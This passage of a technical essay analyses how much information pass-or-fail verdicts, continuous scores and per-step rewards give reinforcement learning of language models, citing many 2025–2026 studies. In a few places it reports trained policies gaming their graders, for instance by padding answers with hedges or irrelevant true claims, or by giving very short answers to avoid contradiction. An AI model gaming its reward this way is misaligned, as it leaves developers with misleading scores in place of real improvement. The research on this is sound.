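As the starting policy gets worse, the required shift grows slowly, but the number of verdicts required grows very fast. Millidge likewise argues that reinforcement learning can finish tasks that lie a few bits away from the base model but could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage of "mid-training" on examples of the target behaviour, which raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts.

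The table can overstate how much information the verdicts have to supply. If a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and no other answer more than 10% of the time, it could reach certainty by always giving its most common answer. This shift of 1.3 bits requires no information from the grader. A large shift can also consist of many small ones. A policy that succeeds half the time on each of a task's twenty steps passes the full task about one time in a million, but it is only 1 bit away from certainty on each step. Verdicts on the full task would almost never be a pass, so the policy would have to practise on shorter tasks first.

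Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$, the probability of a correct rollout, rather than $\log p$. It therefore doesn't try to minimise the number of bits that remain. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% removes one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 100%, but the second change increases the average reward 50 times as much. As a result, training puts little weight on the hard problems with the most bits left to remove.

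### Thirteen parameters and a few tokens

The most striking support for this view is the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained, using a method they call TinyLoRA. For each frozen weight matrix $W$, the method finds the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly and lets training recombine them in a few predetermined ways:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\right)V^\top.$$

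Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe those directions (the researchers kept two per matrix), and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so a few numbers can alter the whole network.

The reported gain of 15 points on GSM8K may be overstated. In their full results, Morris and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% before training, not 76%, which would leave a gain of about 4 points. The harder benchmarks are better evidence. Training 13 parameters on 8,523 difficult problems from MATH raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 parameters raised the average to 53.2%.

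The run used about 205,000 verdicts, but all its changes to the model fit in 208 bits, so the model must already have contained nearly all of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and training only had to change the model's style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. They also found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, which fits that explanation.

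The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% on GsM8K and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. But the supervised examples did not come from the model itself, so the gap might be due more to unfamiliar examples than to any advantage of verdicts. The experiments also cover only maths.

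Reinforcement learning also concentrates its changes to a model's behaviour in a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the probabilities that trained and base models assigned to each next token in the trained models' responses. For two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% and more than 98% of positions. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote progressively raised its accuracy to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to the base level.

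This is good evidence that a few decisions account for most of the gain, but it doesn't measure the number of bits. In a 10,000-token response, 17% of positions is still 1,700 tokens. The base model was already confident at many of the unchanged positions, so there was little to change.

Fast gains are also not guaranteed. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic problems in diagnosing failed AI training runs, with partial credit from an automatic grader. Fifteen steps of GRPO took the base model from 0.311 to 0.314, whereas 1,200 worked examples brought it to 0.785 on the hard split. Another 60 steps of GRPO after the examples added 0.22 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every rollout, so there was probably little difference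 between rollouts for GRPO to learn from. The 15-step run was short, but Millidge says that ten steps are sometimes enough.

### Which correct answer to prefer

The main objection is that a verdict doesn't indicate which of many correct responses the policy should give. Dymetman shows that whenever at least two responses pass, infinitely many policies achieve the maximum reward, since any way of dividing the probability among passing responses scores 1. In one of Dymetman's examples there are five possible responses, of which the first three pass:

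| Policy | Probabilities of the five responses | Average reward | Distance from base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Base model with failures removed | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Always the first response | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.32 |

Dymetman calls the middle policy the filtered model. It keeps the base model's relative preferences among correct responses. For any policy $\pi$ that always passes, the distance from the base model splits into two parts:

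$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log_2\frac{1}{p} + D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{filtered}}).$$

The policy that always gives the first response has moved 1 bit to satisfy the grader and another 2.32 bits for no benefit. Nothing in the verdicts justifies those extra bits.

Training can still drift in that direction, making the model's responses less diverse. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve in many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's level. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of diversity to the objective of maximising average reward. In a simple case, where a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the gradient for response $y$ is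 $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - p)$. In Dymetman's example, the gradient is 0.11 for the second response and 0.05 for the first, although both are correct. The second response's lead grows simply because the policy samples it more often.

A penalty for departing from the base model breaks the tie. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the best possible policy approaches the filtered model. But at the settings people use, the penalty favours the filtered model only slightly. Morris and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 in their MATH runs. At that value, always giving the first response scores only 0.0016 lower on this objective than the filtered model does, when a correct answer is worth 1. (Penalties normally use natural logarithms, in which 2.32 bits is 1.61.) A much larger $\beta$ preserves more diversity but leads to more failures.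 In the ideal case, a policy that starts at a 50% pass rate ends at 90% when $\beta$ is 0.45.

Small penalties can also fail because the policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three symbols that pass if the first and last match, using a policy whose choice of last symbol could depend only on the middle one. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it put 97% on one. Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when training started with a very small penalty, though starting from a solution found with a larger penalty helped considerably.

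Shenfeld and colleagues answer this objection by proving that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no penalty, policy gradient training converges to the always-passing policy closest to its starting point. If so, the base model supplies the preferences that the verdicts omit. However, the theorem assumes a convex family of policies and treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's responses and refitting it to the ones that pass. The simple gradient above does not follow that path, since it changes the ratio between two correct responses from the first step. In their experiments, GRPO stays closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does, but that is a weaker result than reaching the closest always-passing policy.

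Even if the reply holds, it only helps when the base model already has the preferences the developer wants. In the example of the multiples of 3, rollouts A and B both get the right total, but B justifies a step with a false claim. The filtered model would produce A and B in the same ratio as the base model did, and however many verdicts it received on the final answer, they would not directly teach it to prefer A.

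### Comparisons that change only the reward

Both views predict that reinforcement learning works well on strong base models and badly on weak ones, so most existing results fit either. They differ on what should happen when a developer makes the reward more detailed but keeps the model, data and training method fixed. If a pass-or-fail verdict is a severe bottleneck, the extra detail should help even when it is only loosely related to success. If a few well-aimed bits are enough, the extra detail should make little difference, and it could do harm if it rewards something slightly different from success.

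In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared pass-or-fail and partial-credit rewards by training Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, using GRPO with five rollouts per group. One reward gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words, and a third added a small minimum reward for a properly formatted answer. After at most 180 steps, the average rate of exact matches on seven benchmarks was 27.1% with the pass-or-fail reward and 30.5% and 30.7% with the other two. The pass-or-fail reward came last with all three random seeds, even though it directly rewarded exact matches.

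This favours the bottleneck view, at least for a small model. The researchers calculate that a reward chosen in advance would have about a 4% chance of coming last three times by luck alone. They also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, and one pass-or-fail run largely caught up when it trained for longer.

The cause may have been too little variation in reward within groups, more than too few bits in each verdict. When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched exactly, so at least 78% of groups of five would have provided none. Jayadas and colleagues suspect this too, but they did not record the reward variance within groups. They note that larger groups might have fixed the problem without a richer reward.

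A more decisive experiment would vary the group size along with the reward, so that a verdict and a score could be compared with the same number of groups that give no training signal. It should also include a score whose extra levels are random, to check that any benefit comes from information and not just from having more distinct values. Repeating the experiment on base models with different starting pass rates would test Millidge's account most directly, because if it is right, the richer reward's advantage should shrink as the base model gets closer to the target.

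## How much information a continuous score adds

A continuous score carries information only as far as the grader can reproduce it. A scale from 0 to 1 with six decimals has about a million possible scores, so a score could carry up to 19.9 bits. But if a grader gives a response 0.734918 today and might give it anything from 0.70 to 0.77 tomorrow, almost everything after the first decimal is noise. Even an exactly reproducible score may depend partly on things the developer doesn't care about.

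### Levels and noise

A score with $2^b$ distinguishable levels carries at most $b$ bits, so 4 levels allow up to 2 bits and 16 levels allow up to 4. The limit is the reward's entropy, as in the one-bit bound on a verdict, and *STRIDE* (2026) uses the same inequality. Morris and colleagues note that the rewards for a group of $k$ rollouts carry at most $k$ times the entropy of one reward. Eight rollouts with a 4-level score can therefore carry up to 16 bits, compared with 8 for eight verdicts.

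Random error lowers these ceilings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality of the response plus random error, cut into whole-number bands. Leaving out the bands, let $Q$ be a response's quality under the grader's standard, with variance $S$, and let the score be $R = Q + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has variance $N$. If quality and error are independent and both Gaussian (bell-shaped), then

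$$I(R;Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

This works because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance. The score has variance $S+N$ when the quality is unknown and $N$ when it is known, and the mutual information is the difference between the two entropies. The ratio $S/N$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The last column below shows how much information remains if a developer turns the same noisy score into a verdict by passing the top half.

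| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits in the score | Error-free levels with the same information | Bits after conversion to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 10 | 0.90 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, a score carries one bit however many decimals it has. Averaging five independent gradings would raise the ratio to 15 and double the information, but would take five times as much grading. A score always carries more information than the verdict made from it. The difference is 2.4 bits for a precise grader with a ratio of 100, but only 0.2 bits for a noisy one with a ratio of 1.

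The Gaussian assumption matters most when quality has only a few real levels. If responses are either right or wrong, a score carries at most 1 bit about whether a response is right, no matter how small the error. The formula also counts only random error as noise. If a grader consistently prefers long answers, repeated gradings will reproduce that preference, and the formula will count it as signal.

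Measured signal-to-noise ratios for language-model judges are low. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade 58 responses 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single score, meaning the share of its variance that reflects differences between responses, was 0.58 for one judge and 0.77 for the other. This gives signal-to-noise ratios of 1.4 and 3.3, or 0.6 and 1.1 bits per score. A scale of ten whole numbers could carry up to 3.3 bits. Newer judges may well be more consistent. But these figures include differences between questions, which don't help GRPO because it compares responses to the same question. Yagubyan deliberately chose two good responses to each question, and their average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

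Comparisons between attempts at one problem can be much less stable than the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the attempts. But the three rankings of a table's attempts agreed, on average, little more than random rankings would. Their average Kendall's W was 0.36, where identical rankings give 1 and three random rankings average about 0.33. Frequent ties may have lowered this figure, but the top-scoring attempt or attempts were also the same all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables.

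A wider scale doesn't solve this. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people and six language models to grade 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. The models' average scores agreed best with the people's on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

### When every rollout fails

A score has the biggest advantage over a verdict when the policy almost never passes. In the example of adding up the multiples of 3, rollouts C and D both failed, but C scored 0.6 and D scored 0. For a group of rollouts like these, a verdict provides no training signal, but the scores can still push the policy towards C.

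A pass-or-fail reward can leave nearly all of the training data without a training signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), such a reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 responses, and responses that met around 90% of the grading rubric got nothing. With six rollouts per group, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no passing response and so provided no training signal. At this pass rate of 0.35%, a verdict carries at most 0.034 bits. Graded versions of the reward gave credit to 62.2% of responses.

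Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether such a score helps a policy learn. They trained models to produce a 68-character film quotation exactly. One reward required the whole quotation and deducted for extra text. The other was 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer string. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the quotation. A response no longer than the quotation could get one of at most 69 scores, so the score carried at most about 6.1 bits. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation.

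| Model | Before training | After training on the verdict | After training on the edit-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The score helped only in the middle two rows. Qwen2-7B succeeded often enough to learn from the verdict, though it made little progress for about the first 40 steps. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and training with either reward didn't change that, even though an edit-distance score should still have varied between its attempts. This is probably because any two English sentences share many letters, so a slightly higher score doesn't mean the policy is getting closer to the quotation. Ranking failures helps only if the better ones lead to successes the policy can reach.

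Clay and colleagues first taught some models the quotation by supervised fine-tuning. One of these models then produced an exact match less often when trained on the score than when trained on the verdict. A response with one wrong character loses all of its reward under the verdict but only about 0.015 under the score, so the score gives the model little incentive to correct its last mistake.

How much a score helps also depends on what training does with it. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a score is equivalent to a whole family of verdicts, one for each threshold the response might exceed. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected score is the average pass rate over all thresholds:

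$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

A developer who keeps only one threshold discards every difference between responses on the same side of it. But training on the average score also gives little weight to high thresholds that the policy rarely passes, just as training on the average verdict gives little weight to hard problems. Ramasubramanian and colleagues therefore maximise the average logarithm of the pass rate. For the scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, subtracting the mean gives the top response twice the advantage of the second (0.4 against 0.2), while their method gives it five times the advantage (0.25 against 0.05). In a maze task, their method improved policies that started with a success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise the average score failed. When they rewarded models for making code run faster, policies trained with GRPO on the ordinary average ended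 up copying the original code, even though the score was continuous.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Reward variance measures how much the reward differs among the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r])^2\right].$$

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the starting policy's rewards vary little on each prompt, however accurate the grader is. Let $\bar V$ be the variance of those rewards on each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\bar V^{-1/3}$. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for leaving the starting policy, the maximum response length and the model itself. The bound applies to true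 quality as well as to the grader's reward.

The proof starts from the way a language model turns its outputs into probabilities. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, shifting probability between them hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also close to zero, so the gradient stays small for a long time after training begins.

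For verdicts, reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.0099 at 1% and to zero when every rollout fails. The entropy of the verdict falls with it. For scores, variance can fall while entropy stays the same. Suppose a grader divides the scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 by ten. The order is unchanged and, if there is no noise, so is the information. But the variance falls from 0.14 to 0.0014, and the lower bound on training time rises 4.6-fold. GRPO would undo this change by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but that division also amplifies small differences that are only noise.

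Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a grader puts in the right order, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. A more accurate grader can therefore improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. A perfectly accurate grader might give nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, with large differences only for responses it almost never writes. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a grader can take arbitrarily long to improve true quality. Training can be much faster with a grader that gets almost every pair wrong, if that grader gives a high score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. The same grader can also improve one policy quickly and another slowly.

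*MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on the expected improvement under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The bound is proportional to the reward variance, and it covers only improvement in the reward used for training, which is not always the one the developer cares about.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true quality. They trained five imperfect reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a compressed version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but gave responses scores that were closer together. On a common scale, reward variance was 0.111 for the compressed version, 0.256 for ArmoRM itself and between 0.314 and 0.630 for the imperfect models. The imperfect models ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly.

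Training on the compressed version, which made no ranking errors, raised true quality significantly more slowly than training on less accurate graders. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with a grader's reward variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for a measure that combined variance and accuracy.

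These correlations come from only seven graders, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so accuracy is probably not harmful in general. The imperfect graders' advantage was also temporary, since with longer training on them true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

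### Scores within the limits of a verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a verdict and a score in a method called HERO. A program checks the final answer, then a reward model scores the response. HERO rescales the scores of failed rollouts to between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and those of passed rollouts to between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, the four rollouts in the running example get 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. The score can rank responses within each category, but with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ this small it can't lift a failure above a pass.

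Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then trained it on 2,000 maths problems at a time. They compared HERO with each of its two components on problems whose answers a program can check easily and on problems whose answers it can't. The table gives average accuracy (%).

| Training problems | Test problems | Score only | Verdict only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
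| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

The score alone did worse than the verdict in three of the four rows, so the reward model's extra levels did not make up for its errors. In the third row, training on verdicts left the model slightly worse than at the start (48.2%), probably because of errors in the verdicts. On a separate set of hard-to-check problems, the program accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of correct ones. The reward model, with a lenient threshold, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

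HERO did best in every row, and most of its gain seems to have come from grading failures. When Tao and colleagues graded only the failed rollouts and gave every pass the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. This fits the argument about silent groups. However, the results don't isolate the value of extra levels, because scoring the failures can also give credit to correct answers that the program wrongly rejected, and HERO gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary a lot. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference.

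A score may add almost nothing where a verdict already works. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with an exact-match verdict, then repeated the training with partial credit for overlapping words and changed nothing else. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0% with the verdict and 48.2% with partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues had found a gain of more than 3 points from a similar change, but they used a smaller model and GRPO with groups of five. *Knowing When to Ask* used PPO, which doesn't take its baseline from the group, so a failed rollout can still produce an update when all the others fail too. This may explain why partial credit mattered less.

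Adding levels to a reward can make it slightly worse if the levels are noisy. In *R3S* (2026), the grader judged translations of maths problems by whether a model could still solve them. A three-level reward based on the share of successful attempts led to an average accuracy of 46.8%, against 47.4% for a pass-or-fail verdict that required only one success. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from a noisier reward, since a few attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate.

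### Errors the policy can learn

The main argument against continuous scores is that their extra levels may contain errors that a policy can learn to exploit. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that popular reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Novak Djokovic (singles) and Robert Farah (doubles) were both correct answers, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

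Such errors needn't affect accuracy on pairs where one response is better. Suppose true quality comes in whole-number levels and the grader adds an error of less than half a level. The better response will then always score higher, but nearly any two equally good responses will get different scores. If there are two levels of quality and the grader spreads each over 16 distinguishable scores, the score can carry 5 bits about the grader's standard, but only 1 of them is about quality. Grading the same response again won't reveal that the other 4 are noise, because the grader makes the same error each time.

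For this reason, Viswanathan and colleagues argue that reward variance helps when the responses differ in quality, but that variance between equally good responses teaches the policy the grader's errors, so more variance is not always better. They tested this by training reward models on a mix of preferences for correctly following instructions and preferences for hedging words such as "possibly". When a fifth of the preferences concerned hedging, the policy at first got better at the task, then filled its answers with hedges and got worse.

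Their remedy is to merge scores that the reward model can't reliably distinguish. They score each response four times with random parts of the reward model switched off, group responses whose scores are probably equivalent, and use the rank of each group as the reward. Across four public reward models, three benchmarks and two strengths of KL penalty, this improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none significantly worse, although one average on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% when one of the three runs failed. Passing the top half of responses was not a good substitute. With Skywork V1, it separated only 68% of better–worse pairs, compared with 97% for the merged scores and 99% for the raw ones.

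Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found that a pass-or-fail verdict was clearly better than two other rewards at reducing hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The verdict was 1 if a language model found no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. The other rewards were VeriScore, which is the share of a response's claims that the documents support, and a 0–10 rating of general quality. All three runs used GRPO on Qwen3-8B.

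| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (general chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Verdict | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| 0–10 quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |

VeriScore came close to the verdict on long answers, but it greatly reduced their quality. Policies could raise their VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant statements or by keeping to vague, obviously true ones. The verdict cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. The comparison on short answers is less fair to VeriScore, because the verdict explicitly gave full credit for "I don't know" and the test counted only wrong answers as failures.

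These rewards differ in more than their number of levels, so the additional experiments are more informative. When Chen and colleagues asked the same checker for a 0–10 factuality rating instead of a verdict, the policy exploited the checker's tendency to rate certain styles higher. This is close to a direct test of extra levels, and the verdict did better. But VeriScore remained sensitive to style even when converted to a verdict with a threshold of 0.5, so having only two levels was not enough. It also mattered that the checker judged the whole response. With a weak KL penalty, the policy exploited the checker's verdict too, by learning to give very short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict.

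A score should do better than a verdict when the policy rarely passes, better failures are steps towards success, and the grader can rank them consistently. Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at the quotation met these conditions, and the failures that HERO graded largely did too. A verdict should do better when the policy already passes sometimes, many responses are equally good, and finer scores mostly reflect style, as in the hallucination experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the similar rule that a verdict is enough if groups already contain both passes and failures. Its example of a bad score is a search agent's reward for overlapping words, which varied within groups as intended but led to needless tool calls and then collapse. It recommends scores that measure the goal itself, such as the overlap between the predicted and true boxes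 when a model has to locate an object in an image.

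## Whether per-step rewards teach more than a final verdict

A grader that marks every step can reveal more about one rollout than a grader that returns a single verdict. If a rollout $y$ has $S$ steps and each gets a mark $m_t$ of right or wrong, the limit rises from one bit to $S$ bits. The marks usually carry fewer, because one often helps to predict the next:

$$H(m_1,\dots,m_S\mid y)=\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(m_t\mid m_1,\dots,m_{t-1},y)\le S.$$

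Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one mark that remains after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose a grader fails every step after the first mistake, because those steps rest on a false result. Ten marks can then form only 11 patterns, one for each position of the first mistake and one for no mistake, so they carry at most 3.5 bits.

Independent marks also carry well under $S$ bits if most steps are right. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and a solution passes only if all ten are right.

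| What the grader reports | Bits per rollout, at most |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.97 |
| Position of the first mistake, if any | 2.30 |
| All ten marks | 2.86 |

The marks carry about three times as much information as the verdict, and most of the difference comes from locating the first mistake.

This advantage matters less if the policy can get the same information from verdicts on other rollouts. If a kind of step often ruins solutions, rollouts that contain it pass less often, and the difference becomes detectable with enough verdicts. Theorists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how many verdicts are needed.

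### How quickly an early mistake fades from the verdict

Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that the information the final outcome carries about an early step can decay exponentially with the number of steps that follow. The proof compares two possibilities, for example that step $t$ is sound or that it contains an error, and assumes that all later steps work the same way in both cases. It treats partial solutions with the same content as the same state, even if their wording differs.

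Right after step $t$, the two possibilities lead to different distributions of states. Emadi measures the difference by the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\Delta^2$, which is zero if the distributions are identical. Each later step multiplies this divergence by at most $\eta$, the contraction coefficient, because later steps can repair an error or introduce one. If the task has $H$ steps, the divergence between the two distributions of verdicts is at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$.

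To tell the two possibilities apart from verdicts alone, with a combined error rate of at most $\epsilon$, a learner needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

rollouts. Dropping the factor $(1-\epsilon)^2$ and solving for the number of remaining steps gives the critical horizon:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

Emadi works through a case with a contraction of 0.85, a signal $\Delta^2$ of 0.2 and 10,000 samples. The horizon is $\ln(2{,}000)/\ln(1/0.85) = 7.60/0.163$, or about 47 steps. More than that many steps from the end, verdicts can't reliably show whether a step was good.

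These numbers are easier to interpret in a model with only two states, sound and unsound. A contraction of 0.85 corresponds to a 3.9% chance of switching state at each step. A bad step produces a signal of roughly 0.2 if it lowers the chance of a sound partial solution from 72% to 50%. Each later step shrinks that 22-point gap by about 8%, so after 47 steps only half a percentage point is left. The standard error of a pass rate measured on 10,000 rollouts is also about half a point, so the effect of the bad step is no larger than the noise.

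Ten times as many rollouts would extend this horizon by only 14 steps. An intermediate mark helps much more, because a step's effect then has to stay detectable only until the next mark. In a 50-step task with these values, one mark near the middle would bring every step within the horizon. This supports occasional checks, but not necessarily a reward for every step. With a contraction of 0.9, the horizon would be 72 steps, so by this formula the task would need no intermediate marks.

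The formula gives an outer limit, so a step inside the horizon may still be hard to judge. The limit also depends heavily on $\eta$, which is hard to determine for real reasoning. If later steps neither repair nor introduce errors, $\eta$ is 1 and the signal doesn't fade. In the running example, rollout D counts 34 multiples instead of 33, and the correct arithmetic that follows carries the mistake through to the answer. Emadi's main tests of the decay used synthetic chains with known contraction, while the tests with language models covered other predictions.

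One of those predictions is that $W$ rollouts whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$ are worth only $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the effective number of independent rollouts levelled off at 2.2. But rollouts sampled separately from one policy on the same prompt are independent given that prompt, so the correlation probably comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. If so, the cap limits how much we can learn about problems in general from a larger group, but a larger group still measures the pass rate on one prompt more accurately.

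### When the total reward is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Their main theorem covers a fixed set of rollouts, each labeled only with its total reward. They fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums best match the totals. Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then train on these fitted rewards.

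Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the fitted function. With $n$ rollouts and a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate functions, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a fixed error, the number of rollouts has to grow in proportion to $H^3C$, where $H$ is the number of steps. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many rollouts, so the growth is far from exponential.

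Errors in the fitted rewards that cancel in one rollout can show up in another that shares some of its steps. Suppose the data contain two ways to begin a task, A and B, and two ways to finish it, X and Y, all passing through the same midpoint. If the fitted function gives A 0.2 too much and X 0.2 too little, the total for A followed by X is correct. But the data also contain A followed by Y and B followed by X, and those totals will be wrong unless Y is also 0.2 too low and B 0.2 too high. If they are, the errors cancel on every route and do no harm.

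This argument needs data in which different beginnings and endings meet, and the coefficient $C$ measures whether the data are rich enough. It is called the state-action concentrability coefficient, and it compares how often the policy of interest and the policy that collected the data reach each state $s$ and take each action $a$ there:

$$C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

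In a task with 20 successive left-or-right choices, the data might come from random choices while the policy of interest always chooses left. If the state before each choice doesn't depend on the earlier choices, each left choice appears in half of the data and $C$ is 2. If the state includes the full history, the policy's last state-action pair contains all 20 left choices. Random choices produce that sequence about once in a million rollouts, so $C$ is about a million.

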